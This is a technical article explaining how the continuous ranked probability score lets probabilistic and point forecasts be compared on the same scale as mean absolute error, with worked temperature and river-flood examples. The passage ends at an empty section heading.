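# Do probabilistic forecasts beat point forecasts on the same error metric? Measuring the gain from forecasting a distribution

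## What is a probabilistic forecast, and how can it be scored on the same scale as a point forecast?

A *point forecast* predicts an uncertain quantity with a single number, such as 20 °C for the temperature at noon tomorrow. A *probabilistic forecast* gives a probability distribution over the possible temperatures. Meteorologists, hydrologists, epidemiologists and economists publish both kinds, often for the same quantity, and anyone who has to choose between them needs a way to score them once the outcome is known.

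If a point forecast is 20 °C and the thermometer shows 23 °C, the *absolute error* is 3 °C. The average of these errors over many days is the *mean absolute error* (MAE). A distribution has no single distance from the outcome, so scoring it requires a rule that turns the distribution and the outcome into a penalty. A common choice is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). Like the absolute error, it is measured in degrees, and lower is better. When the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so forecasters can rank both kinds of forecast in one table. A distribution whose probabilities are right will score up to 50% lower on average than its own median, and about 29% lower if it is Gaussian, even though it contains no better information about what the temperature will be.

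### Distributions, quantiles and calibration

Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's noon temperature with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred at 20 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C. This is the *predictive distribution*. Its cumulative distribution function, F(x), is the probability that the temperature will be x or lower, so F(20) is 0.5 and F(23) is about 0.84.

Reading the same curve in the other direction gives *quantiles*. The quantile at level τ is the temperature that the outcome will be at or below with probability τ. In the example, the 10% quantile is 16.2 °C, the 50% quantile (the median) is 20 °C and the 90% quantile is 23.8 °C. The forecast therefore gives an 80% probability that the temperature will be between 16.2 and 23.8 °C.

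A forecaster needs temperatures from many days to judge whether those probabilities were any good. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, call a forecast *calibrated* if the outcome is indistinguishable from a random draw from the predictive distribution. To check this, a forecaster computes F at each day's observed temperature and looks at how the values spread between 0 and 1. For calibrated forecasts they spread evenly, so one outcome in ten falls below the 10% quantile and one in ten above the 90% quantile. If the distributions are too narrow, the values pile up near 0 and 1.

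Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather can issue the historical record for the date as the predictive distribution. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the example of the maximum temperature in Seattle on July 4. A forecast built from past July 4ths is calibrated by construction, but it often spreads probability over a wide range and so lacks *sharpness*. Unlike calibration, which depends on forecasts and outcomes together, sharpness depends only on the forecast. Gneiting and Raftery's aim for probabilistic forecasting is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

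### What a single number aims at

When a forecaster must reduce a distribution to one number, the best choice depends on how errors are penalized. Suppose, for simplicity, that tomorrow's temperature will be 18 °C with probability 0.25, 20 °C with probability 0.5, and 24 °C with probability 0.25. The median is 20 °C and the mean is 20.5 °C.

| Point forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
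|---|---|---|
| 20 °C (median) | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| 20.5 °C (mean) | 1.75 | 4.75 |

For any distribution that has both a median and a mean, the median minimizes expected absolute error and the mean minimizes expected squared error. Raising a point forecast by a small step moves it that much farther from every outcome below it and that much closer to every outcome above it. Expected absolute error therefore stops falling when half the probability lies on each side of the forecast, which is the median. Squared error gives large distances more weight, so the two sides balance at the mean instead.

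*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009; published 2011) shows that a well-informed forecaster can score worse than an uninformed one when nobody states whether to forecast the mean or the median. The paper simulates 100,000 days of a volatile asset whose value is usually small and occasionally very large. The "statistician" knows the process and forecasts the true mean for each day, while the "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. The pessimist has the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median, not the mean, minimizes expected absolute error. A forecaster who has the statistician's knowledge but issues the median, which here is a little under half the mean, gets 0.86.

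This matters when comparing a point forecast with a distribution, because the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. A model fitted to minimise squared error forecasts the mean. If the outcomes are skewed, its MAE will be higher than if it had forecast the median, which gives the distribution an advantage unrelated to being probabilistic. The mismatch is common. Gneiting counted 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that summarised forecast performance with an average error; 58 used squared error and 8 used absolute error. *Prediction scores*, a documentation page for the statistical software package inlabru, notes that applied papers often compute absolute error from the predictive mean because the median is harder to obtain.

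### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* S(F, y) gives a penalty for the predictive distribution F when the outcome is y. The minimum to ask of it is that forecasters should not be able to improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. Formally, a scoring rule is *proper* if, whenever the outcome Y follows a distribution G,

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every alternative forecast F.

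It is *strictly proper* if only G itself reaches the minimum. (Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards, so their inequality points the other way.)

Scoring rules that look reasonable can fail this test. For example, absolute error can be extended to a distribution by taking the average distance between the outcome y and a random draw X from the forecast, E|X − y|. A forecaster who holds the three-value belief above and reports it honestly has an expected penalty of 2.25 °C, since both the draw and the outcome vary. Reporting 20 °C with certainty lowers the expected penalty to 1.5 °C. The forecaster does better by hiding the uncertainty, so a competition scored this way would encourage entrants to submit single numbers, whatever they believed. Gneiting and Raftery point to the same flaw in rules based on squared distances, including one then popular for choosing between statistical models.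 Under those rules, a forecaster does best by reporting the mean as if it were certain.

### The CRPS in three forms

The CRPS corrects the average distance by subtracting a measure of the forecast's own spread. It can be calculated with three equivalent formulas, each useful for a different purpose.

The *threshold form* is the usual definition:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 if the observed temperature y is at or below the threshold x, and 0 otherwise. F(x) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be x or lower. The squared difference between the two is the Brier score, the standard penalty for the probability of a yes/no event, and the CRPS adds up this score over all thresholds.

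The *distance form* is

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent random draws from F. This is the average distance from the outcome minus half the average distance between two draws.

To see that these agree, take the three-value forecast and suppose the thermometer shows 21 °C. The threshold form needs the squared difference on each stretch of the temperature scale, multiplied by the length of the stretch:

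| Temperature range | F(x) | Step | Squared difference | Length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 °C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 2 | 0.1250 |
| 20 to 21 °C | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 | 1 | 0.5625 |
| 21 to 24 °C | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |

The two curves coincide below 18 °C and above 24 °C, so those ranges add nothing, and the total is 0.875 °C. The distance form gives the same score. The average distance from 21 °C is 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 2 °C, and two independent draws from the forecast differ by 2.25 °C on average. Subtracting half that difference from the average distance gives 2 − 1.125 = 0.875 °C.

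The CRPS gives credit for spread because it squares the gap between the two cumulative distribution functions before adding it up. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (Ruparell, Hunt, Cloke and colleagues, 2025), a memorandum from the European weather centre ECMWF, describes the score as the area between the two functions, which is a helpful picture but not quite the formula, because it leaves out the squaring. In the example, the plain area is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 2, which equals the average distance E|X − y|, the improper rule from the previous section.

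It also makes the score proper, and the reason is visible one threshold at a time. If the true probability of "x or lower" is G(x), the expected squared difference at that threshold is

(F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)).

The forecaster controls only the left-hand term, which is zero when F(x) equals G(x). The expected CRPS adds these terms over all thresholds, so it is lowest when F matches G everywhere. Its minimum is the sum of the G(x)(1 − G(x)) terms, which measures how spread out the truth is and equals half the average distance between two draws from G. With the three-value belief, an honest report now has an expected penalty of 1.125 °C, compared with 1.5 °C for a confident "20".

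The *quantile form* starts from the penalty for forecasting one quantile, called the *pinball loss*. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, the loss is τ(y − q) if the outcome is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. A forecast of the 90% quantile thus costs 0.9 for each degree by which the outcome exceeds it and only 0.1 for each degree by which the outcome falls short. The CRPS is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels:

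CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ (pinball loss of the τ-quantile of F) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

In the example, 18 °C is the quantile for levels up to 0.25, 20 °C for levels from there to 0.75, and 24 °C for the rest. Their contributions are 0.09375, 0.25 and 0.09375, which add up to 0.4375, and doubling that gives 0.875 again. The formula doubles the sum because pinball loss at the median is half the absolute error. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen print the formula without the 2, an error that would halve the distribution's score but leave the point forecast's unchanged.

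Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, give the quantile form of the CRPS a practical meaning. People deciding how high a river to prepare for face a cost for each extra unit of protection and a loss for each unit by which the river exceeds it. Someone whose cost is a tenth of the loss minimises expected expense by preparing for the 90% quantile, and someone whose cost is half the loss does so by preparing for the median. The CRPS is the resulting expense, suitably rescaled and averaged over all cost-to-loss ratios between 0 and 1, with each ratio weighted equally. A predictive distribution gives each of these people the quantile for their own ratio, while a point forecast gives them all the same number.

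### From the CRPS back to absolute error

A point forecast m can be written as a distribution that puts all its probability on m, called a *point mass*. Its cumulative distribution function steps from 0 to 1 at m, and the outcome's function steps from 0 to 1 at y. The two functions differ by 1 between m and y and are equal everywhere else, so the integral of their squared difference is |m − y|, the absolute error.

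The distance form gives the same result. Every draw from a point mass equals m, so E|X − y| is |m − y|. Two draws never differ, so the subtracted spread term, which improves a distribution's score, is zero for a point forecast.

Gneiting and Raftery give a closed formula for the CRPS of a Gaussian. For tomorrow's forecast, which has a centre of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, the formula gives these single-day scores:

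| Temperature at noon | Absolute error of the median | CRPS of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0 | 0.70 |
| 21 °C | 1 | 0.83 |
| 23 °C | 3 | 1.81 |
| 26 °C | 6 | 4.36 |

The single number scores better if the temperature lands within about 0.8 °C of the median, and the distribution scores better otherwise. Far from the median, the distribution's advantage approaches half the average distance between two random draws from the distribution, which is about 1.7 °C here. The distribution never scores zero because it never puts all its probability on the temperature that occurred.

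### One table for both kinds of forecast

The CRPS is a proper score for distributions, has the same unit as the outcome, and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. The mean CRPS of a probabilistic forecast can therefore be compared directly with the MAE of a point forecast over the same cases, and the lower value is better.

The score predates this use of it by about thirty years. In *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, Matheson and Winkler (1973) wanted a way to pay people for stating their beliefs honestly. They started with a reward for a single yes/no probability and noted that a subject who does not know which threshold will count should report the whole distribution truthfully. They then integrated over thresholds so that the payment would not depend on an arbitrary choice. In a footnote, they credit Brown with an apparently equivalent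 rule derived another way. They also built a second family of scores by integrating over quantile levels, starting from the "newsboy problem", in which a seller must decide how many papers to order. They considered the two families completely different, but the quantile derivation by Laio and Tamea shows that both include the CRPS. The working paper, which became *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976), does not discuss scoring point forecasts.

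The meteorologist Hans Hersbach noted in a 2000 paper on the CRPS for ensemble forecasts that the score reduces to the mean absolute error for a deterministic forecast. Gneiting drew the consequence in slides for a 2004 workshop, and he and Raftery repeated it in the 2005 report that became their much-cited 2007 article: the CRPS "provides a direct way of comparing deterministic and probabilistic forecasts". The algebra guarantees that the comparison is direct, but it cannot settle whether a forecaster who says "20" should be scored as if certain of 20.

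One can also reduce the distribution to its median and score both forecasts by absolute error, instead of treating the point forecast as a distribution. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend using absolute error this way for such comparisons. A point forecast gets the same score under both methods, but a distribution gets two different scores. The difference between those two scores is the *gain over its own median*, which is important to distinguish from the gain that comes from better information.

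An early table by Laio and Tamea compares single-number and probabilistic forecasts of the hourly discharge of the Tanaro, a river in north-west Italy, during a flood in November 2002. The best single-number forecast came from one setting of their model. The ensemble collected the forecasts of 100 settings, and the full predictive distribution added to these the errors that each setting typically makes. They also scored the median of the full distribution as a point forecast.

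| Forecast | CRPS 1 hour ahead (m³/s) | CRPS 6 hours ahead (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-number forecast | 10.1 | 41.7 |
| Median of the full distribution | 10.2 | 31.1 |
| Ensemble | 8.8 | 25.8 |
| Full distribution | 7.7 | 23.6 |

Six hours ahead, the full distribution improved on the best point forecast by 18.1 m³/s. Its median alone improved on that forecast by 10.6 m³/s, so more than half of the gain came from a better central value. One hour ahead, the median was no better than the best point forecast, and the whole improvement came from scoring the spread. These figures cover two weeks on one river, so the size of the gains may not be typical.

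Studies often convert mean scores into a *skill score*, which is one minus the ratio of a forecast's mean score to a reference forecast's. Six hours ahead, the full distribution has a skill of 1 − 23.6/41.7, or 0.43, relative to the best single number. Skill scores help when some places or seasons are harder to forecast than others, but what they measure depends on the reference. Relative to the distribution's own median, the skill is only 0.24. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

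Laio and Tamea had doubts about ranking forecasts by the CRPS alone. The CRPS gives equal weight to all cost-to-loss ratios, and in half of these protection costs more than half of what a flood would destroy, which they thought unrealistic for rivers. They preferred to plot the expected expense against the ratio so that users could find the expense at their own ratio. This objection is fair, and it also applies to absolute error, which is the same average for a single-number forecast.

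*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) compares physics-based and AI weather models that produce single values. Instead of scoring these values directly, it applies the same statistical postprocessing to each model's output and scores the resulting distributions by CRPS. These distributions resemble *dressed point forecasts*, which are point forecasts turned into distributions by adding a spread estimated from errors.

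### Why not another score?

Squared error, the more popular measure for point forecasts, can be applied to a distribution by squaring the distance between the outcome and the distribution's mean. The score then depends only on the mean. A forecast of 20 °C give or take 1 °C, a forecast of 20 °C give or take 10 °C and a point forecast of 20 °C all receive the same score. This makes squared error a proper scoring rule for distributions, but not a strictly proper one. It can show which forecast has the better mean, but not whether the rest of the distribution was useful.

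The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability or probability density that the forecast assigned to what happened, does not work for point forecasts. If temperatures are recorded in whole degrees, a point forecast of 20 °C gives probability zero to 21 °C, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A single miss therefore makes the forecaster's average minus infinity, and later forecasts cannot raise it. Organisers can cap the penalty, as the American influenza forecasting challenge FluSight did at −10, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the capped score is no longer proper.

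The logarithmic score also ignores distance. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with an expected value of 60 and a narrower one with an expected value of 80. The forecast of 60 gets a slightly better logarithmic score because its longer tail gave 190 a little more probability. The forecast of 80 does better on a score of the CRPS type, with 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better), because more of its probability was close to 190. If the count is the number of hospital beds needed, they argue, the forecast of 80 was more useful. Absolute error would also rank that forecast first, and the CRPS is the natural extension of absolute error partly because both take distance into account.

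However, the CRPS stays finite even for a forecast that had ruled out what happened, and that penalty may be too small where one bad miss does serious harm. The CRPS can also need many cases to detect a distribution with the wrong shape. In a simulation by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen with 1,000 forecasts and outcomes drawn from Gaussian distributions, the CRPS ranked a log-normal forecast above a Gaussian one whose parameters came from the same data. The logarithmic score ranked the two correctly, and with a million cases both scores did so.

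### Forecasts given as intervals

Many organisations publish a handful of quantiles rather than a single number or a full distribution. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations in the United States, asked each team for a median and 11 central prediction intervals, ranging from 10% to 98%. Computing the CRPS requires the whole curve F, so Bracher and colleagues describe a version for this format, the *weighted interval score* (WIS).

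Its building block is the *interval score*. For an interval meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is the width of the interval, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, if it does. Narrow intervals cost less, but missing with a supposedly safe interval is expensive: 10 per degree for an 80% interval and 100 per degree for a 98% one. With K intervals and a median m, the WIS is

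WIS = (½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ) / (K + ½).

These weights make the WIS equal to twice the average pinball loss over the reported quantiles. The WIS is therefore the quantile form of the CRPS, computed at a finite set of levels instead of all levels, and it approaches the CRPS as evenly spaced levels are added. A single interval gives only a rough match. If the forecaster in the running example publishes just the median of 20 °C and the 80% interval from 16.2 to 23.8 °C, and the temperature reaches 25 °C, the interval score is 7.6 + 10 × 1.2 = 19.6 and the WIS is about 3.0 °C, compared with a CRPS of 3.4 °C for the full Gaussian. With the Hub's 11 intervals, Bracher and colleagues found visible differences between the WIS and the CRPS only in the extreme upper tail of their example.

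The WIS reduces to the absolute error, |y − m|, when a forecast has no intervals or gives the same number for every quantile. Competitions may scale the score differently, however. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition averaged pinball losses over 99 percentiles without doubling them, so its scores are half the corresponding WIS and must be doubled before they are compared with an MAE.

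## How much better than its own median does a distribution score?

In the three-value temperature example, the distribution's expected CRPS is 1.125 °C, which is 25% lower than its median's 1.5 °C. For a correct distribution, this gain always lies between 0 and 50%. It depends only on the distribution's shape, because shifting the temperature scale changes neither score and stretching it multiplies both by the same factor.

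### Why the gain lies between 0 and 50%

Suppose the outcome behaves like a random draw from the forecast F. The first term of the distance form then averages to the distance between two independent draws, E|X − X′|, and subtracting half of it leaves

expected CRPS = ½ E|X − X′|.

(*A hydrologist's guide to the CRPS* has a slip here. It puts a perfect forecast's average distance from the outcome at half the distance between two draws, but the two distances are equal and the score is half of either.)

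A forecaster who issues only the median m has an expected absolute error of E|X − m|, so

gain = 1 − ½ E|X − X′| / E|X − m|.

The lower limit follows from the triangle inequality. The distance between two draws, X and X′, is at most the sum of their distances from the median m, so |X − X′| ≤ |X − m| + |m − X′|. Averaging both sides gives E|X − X′| ≤ 2 E|X − m|. The expected CRPS is half of E|X − X′|, so it never exceeds E|X − m|, the MAE of the median.

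The upper limit comes from fixing the second draw at some value c. The average distance E|X − c| is the expected absolute error of the point forecast c. The median minimizes expected absolute error, so E|X − c| ≥ E|X − m| for every c. Averaging over all values of the second draw gives E|X − X′| ≥ E|X − m|. The expected CRPS is therefore at least half the MAE of the median.

The gain reaches 50% only if every possible outcome is itself a median, which happens when there are two equally likely values, as with a fair coin. The gain would be zero only if two draws never fell strictly on the same side of the median. Among correct forecasts, only a point mass meets that condition, and both scores are then zero.

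Statisticians call E|X − X′| *Gini's mean difference*, and economists use it to measure income inequality. Capaldo and Navarro (2024), in *New multivariate Gini's indices*, prove that E|X − X′| ≤ 2 E|X − m| for any two non-negative quantities with the same distribution, including dependent ones. The two sides are equal when the quantities are perfectly opposed, with one high whenever the other is low. Independent draws often land on the same side of the median. The distance between them is then less than the sum of their distances to the median, and the gain comes from these pairs.

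### Where on the scale the gain arises

The threshold form of the CRPS leads to the same limits and shows why the distribution's shape matters. At each threshold x, the distribution gives a probability F(x) that the outcome is at or below x, while the median alone gives only a yes or no. Let p(x) be the smaller of F(x) and 1 − F(x), which is the probability that the median's answer is wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so the median's expected penalty at this threshold is p. The distribution's expected penalty is F(x)(1 − F(x)), or p(1 − p), which is lower by p².

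The relative saving at a threshold is thus p itself, which can be anything from 0 to ½. Adding up over all thresholds gives

gain = ∫ p(x)² dx / ∫ p(x) dx,

an average of p in which thresholds with a larger p count for more. In the three-value forecast, p is 0.25 at every threshold between 18 and 24 °C and zero elsewhere, so the gain is 25%.

Near the median, p is close to ½, so a flat answer is little better than a guess. Far out in the tails, p is small and a flat answer is nearly always right, so stating the probability reduces the error only slightly. Long tails lower the average gain because p is small over long stretches of the distribution.

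This doesn't require forecasting skill. Someone who issues the historical record for July 4 as a distribution gets the gain over someone who issues the historical median. Gneiting and colleagues compare weather models with a measure whose upper bound is half the mean absolute difference between outcomes. This bound is the score of the historical distribution on those same outcomes, and the measure equals it when a model's output contains no information.

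### The gain for common shapes

*On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014) compares measures of spread for use in robust statistics. Its table lists E|X − X′| and E|X − m|, the only two quantities needed to compute the gain, for several symmetric distributions. The uniform, Gaussian, Student t and Laplace rows below use values from that table, and the other rows follow from the formulas above.

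| Distribution | Expected CRPS | MAE of the median | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin (0 or 1) | 0.250 | 0.500 | 50.0% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 33.3% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.564 | 0.798 | 29.3% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 27.9% |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.692 | 0.949 | 27.1% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 25.0% |
| Log-normal, log-scale 1 | 0.858 | 1.126 | 23.8% |
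| Event with probability 0.1 (0 or 1) | 0.090 | 0.100 | 10.0% |

In the Gaussian row, the median's MAE is √(2/π), or 0.798, standard deviations, which is the average distance of a Gaussian quantity from its centre. The difference between two independent draws is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation √2 times as large, so two draws are 1.128 standard deviations apart on average. Half of that, 0.564, is the distribution's expected score. The ratio of the two scores is √2/2, or 0.707, so the gain is 29.3%. For the running example, a forecast of 20 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the expected scores are 1.69 °C for the distribution and 2.39 °C for the median alone. In a simulation described in a later section, turning point forecasts into distributions reduces the error by almost the same proportion, from an MAE of 5.00 to a CRPS of 3.52.

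The exponential distribution, often used for waiting times, is skewed and so needs the integrals. With a mean of 1, F(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, and the median is the point where e⁻ˣ equals ½, which is ln 2 or 0.693. The median's expected absolute error is the integral of F below the median plus the integral of 1 − F above it:

(0.693 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.693.

The expected CRPS is the integral of F(1 − F), which is e⁻ˣ − e⁻²ˣ, from zero to infinity:

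1 − ½ = 0.5.

The gain is 1 − 0.5/0.693, or 27.9%. Capaldo and Navarro's results give twice these two values, with an average distance of 1 between independent draws and an upper limit of 2 ln 2.

Most of the continuous distributions in the table gain between a quarter and a third, so 29% is a reasonable first guess for a quantity whose distribution has a single moderate peak. It is a poor guess for strongly skewed quantities and for rare events. The gain for the log-normal falls from 23.8% to 11.7% when its log-scale rises from 1 to 2. If the probability of rain is 0.1, the median forecast is "no rain", and the probability forecast improves on it by only 10%.

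These figures assume that the point forecaster issues the median. If the forecaster instead issues the mean of the log-normal, the expected absolute error is 1.263 and the distribution appears to gain 32%. For the event with probability 0.1, forecasting the mean of 0.1 gives an expected absolute error of 0.18 and raises the apparent gain from 10% to 50%. The gain over the mean still cannot exceed 50%, because the average distance from the mean is never greater than the average distance between two draws.

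The Gaussian figure also holds over many days with different spreads. On each day the expected CRPS is 0.707 times the expected absolute error of that day's median, so the averages have the same ratio.

### The link to root-mean-square error

Many studies report the *root-mean-square error* (RMSE), the square root of the mean squared error, instead of the MAE. For unbiased Gaussian forecasts with the same spread every day, the RMSE equals the standard deviation, so a correct forecast has a CRPS of 0.564 times its RMSE. Comparing the CRPS of a distribution with the RMSE of its centre would therefore suggest a gain of 44% instead of 29%, because the RMSE of Gaussian errors is about 25% larger than their MAE.

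Unlike the ratio to the MAE, the ratio to the RMSE changes when some days are harder to forecast than others. Suppose the correct standard deviation is 1 °C on half the days and 3 °C on the other half. The mean CRPS is 0.564 times the average standard deviation of 2 °C, or 1.13 °C. The RMSE is the square root of the average of 1 and 9, or 2.24 °C. It exceeds 2 °C because squaring gives the harder days more weight, so the ratio falls from 0.564 to 0.505.

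Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast verification*, derive the general relation. If the distributions are normal, and any bias or error in the spread does not depend on the forecast distribution itself, the CRPS is a fraction of the RMSE that depends only on how much the spread varies from case to case and how well calibrated the forecasts are. They tested the relation for perfectly calibrated forecasts in simulations of idealised two-dimensional turbulence. It held approximately even though the distributions there were not normal, which suggests that the Gaussian figures are useful rough guides for non-normal distributions too.

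### A badly wrong spread can still beat the median

So far the distribution has been correct. Now suppose the outcome is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecaster has the right centre but states a standard deviation of s. A draw from the forecast and the outcome then differ by a Gaussian amount with variance 1 + s², and two draws from the forecast differ by a Gaussian amount with variance 2s². Putting the average distances into the distance form gives

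expected CRPS = (√(2 + 2s²) − s) / √π.

*Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error* (Leutbecher and Haiden, 2020) gives a longer formula that also covers a biased centre and reduces to this one when the bias is zero. The table shows the effect of misjudging the spread. Its second column gives the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval the forecaster expects to contain 80% of them.

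| Stated standard deviation s | Outcomes inside the "80%" interval | Expected CRPS | Gain over the bare median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.681 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.610 | 23.6% |
| 1 (correct) | 80% | 0.564 | 29.3% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 0.592 | 25.8% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.656 | 17.8% |
| 2.83 | over 99.9% | 0.798 | 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 1.033 | −29.5% |

The distribution scores better than the median, which scores 0.798, for every s between 0 and 2√2 (about 2.83). A forecaster who uses half the correct spread, so that fewer than half the outcomes fall inside the 80% interval, still gets about four fifths of the available gain. A point forecast has s = 0, the extreme of overconfidence, and adding any small spread to it improves the expected score. Beating the median's MAE is therefore very weak evidence that a forecaster's probabilities are good.

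The score also doesn't indicate whether the stated spread was too narrow or too wide. Stated spreads of 0.5 and 1.66 have the same expected CRPS. Camporeale, Chu and colleagues (2018), in *On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models*, show the same ambiguity for a single outcome. If a Gaussian forecast misses by 3 °C, standard deviations of 1.5 °C and about 7.2 °C both score 2.18 °C. They also show that the best spread for a known error is the error divided by √(ln 2), or 1.20 times the error, which gives a CRPS of 0.595 times the error. Even a forecaster who could choose the spread in hindsight would therefore score only about 40% below the absolute error on a single miss, if the distribution stayed Gaussian with the same centre.

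A forecaster who cannot tell easy days from hard ones can still get much of the gain. In the earlier example, with daily standard deviations of 1 and 3 °C, a forecaster who knows which days are which gains 29.3% over the median, while one who states a standard deviation of 1.9 °C every day gains 24.7%. This agrees with Leutbecher and Haiden's observation that the CRPS appears only weakly sensitive to day-to-day variation in spread. Knowing which days are more uncertain accounts for less than a fifth of the gain in this example, although users may care a great deal about it.

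If forecasts are too high or too low by an average of one standard deviation of their error, the longer formula gives the lowest CRPS when the stated spread is about 1.5 times that standard deviation, because the extra width partly compensates for the bias. That score is 0.81, almost the same as the 0.80 of an unbiased bare median.

In *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, Leutbecher and Haiden describe the practical consequence at ECMWF, where the CRPS of raw model output is the main guide for developing medium-range forecasts. Developers who look only at this score will move towards spreads that are too wide, and users who then correct the bias will get underconfident forecasts. Leutbecher and Haiden recommend scoring bias-corrected forecasts as well.

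They checked the formula against the CRPS of real ensemble forecasts for several upper-air variables and found it a good approximation. In one comparison, a new version of ECMWF's model had a CRPS several percent worse for temperatures high above the tropics. According to the formula, a shift in bias of less than 0.1 °C accounted for 86% of the change, and the spread accounted for less than 0.1%.

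### A less accurate forecaster can win

The same arithmetic matters when two forecasters compete. Suppose one publishes only a median, with Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 3 °C. The other publishes a correct Gaussian distribution but knows less, so its standard deviation is 4 °C.

| Forecaster | MAE of the median | Score in a joint CRPS table |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecaster (3 °C) | 2.39 °C | 2.39 °C |
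| Distribution forecaster (4 °C) | 3.19 °C | 2.26 °C |

The second forecaster ranks first in the table even though its median misses by a third more on average. In general, a calibrated Gaussian forecaster beats a rival's bare point forecast as long as the standard deviation of its median's errors is less than √2 times the rival's, or up to 41% larger. The margin is 50% for uniform errors and 33% for Laplace errors. A Gaussian forecaster whose stated spread is half what it should be still has a margin of 31%.

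A distribution whose CRPS is 20% below a rival's MAE may therefore have a better central forecast than the rival, an equally good one or a clearly worse one. To find out which, we need the MAE of the distribution's own median. The next section discusses whether comparing CRPS with MAE is fair to the point forecaster.

### What happens on a single day

The gain is an average, and on some days the bare median scores better. A decomposition by Dave Unger splits the CRPS of a single forecast into three parts:

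CRPS = S₀ + A − W.

Here S₀ is the CRPS that the forecast would get if the outcome equalled its median. It depends only on the forecast, and it is smaller for sharper distributions. A is the absolute error of the median. W is a credit for having given probability to outcomes as far out as the one that occurred. For an outcome y above the median m,

W = 2 ∫ (1 − F(x)) dx, for x from m to y.

For an outcome below the median, F replaces 1 − F and the integral runs from y to m.

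We can derive this by starting with the outcome at the median and moving it up to y. The squared difference in the threshold form changes only between m and y, where it goes from (1 − F)² to F². The change is 2F − 1, or 1 − 2(1 − F). Integrating the 1 gives the distance y − m, which is A, and integrating the 2(1 − F) that is subtracted from it gives W. Above the median 1 − F is at most ½, so W cannot exceed A.

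For the running forecast, S₀ is 0.70 °C. W is zero at 20 °C, 0.87 at 21 °C, 1.89 at 23 °C and 2.34 at 26 °C. As the temperature rises further, W approaches 2.39 °C but never exceeds it. The distribution beats its median on any day when W is larger than S₀. If the forecast is correct, the temperature is close enough to the median for the median alone to score better on about one day in five.

Wagner, Strom and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Verification of Calibrated CDFs*, a set of slides from the American weather agency NOAA, apply the decomposition to a forecast of the maximum temperature at Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025. The median missed by 1.750 degrees, S₀ was 0.313 and W was 1.162, so the score was

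0.313 + 1.750 − 1.162 = 0.901.

The distribution's score that day was thus about half the absolute error of its median. W was 66% of A, which means that at points between the median and the observed temperature, the forecast gave an average probability of about one third to values farther from the median. A much narrower distribution around the same median would have had a smaller S₀, but also a much smaller W.

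For a correct forecast, S₀ also equals the distribution's average saving compared with its median, because both are the integral of p(x)². In the running example, the expected score falls from 2.39 to 1.69 °C, a saving of 0.70 °C, which is exactly S₀. Since S₀ is deducted from W every day, even when the median is exactly right, W must average twice S₀ to leave that saving.

Wagner and colleagues introduce the decomposition to explain why "the CRPS will always be less than the MAE of the median". For correct forecasts, this holds on average, except in the trivial case of a point mass. It doesn't hold in every individual case, because the median alone scores better whenever the outcome is equal or close to it.

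A distribution can also score worse than its own median on average if its spread is far too wide. Suppose the forecaster in the running example states a standard deviation of 9 °C when the correct value is 3 °C. S₀ rises to 2.10 °C, but the average credit W is only 2.01 °C, because temperatures far from 20 °C are much rarer than the forecast implies. The mean CRPS is then 2.49 °C, compared with an MAE of 2.39 °C for the median.

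## Is it fair to score a point forecast as if it claimed certainty?

In the earlier temperature example, the less accurate forecaster ranked first because the joint table scored the rival's single number as a point mass. The rival could object that nobody who forecasts 20 °C thinks 21 °C is impossible. Whether this is a good objection depends on what the organisers asked for and what users do with the number.

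### The case for a point mass

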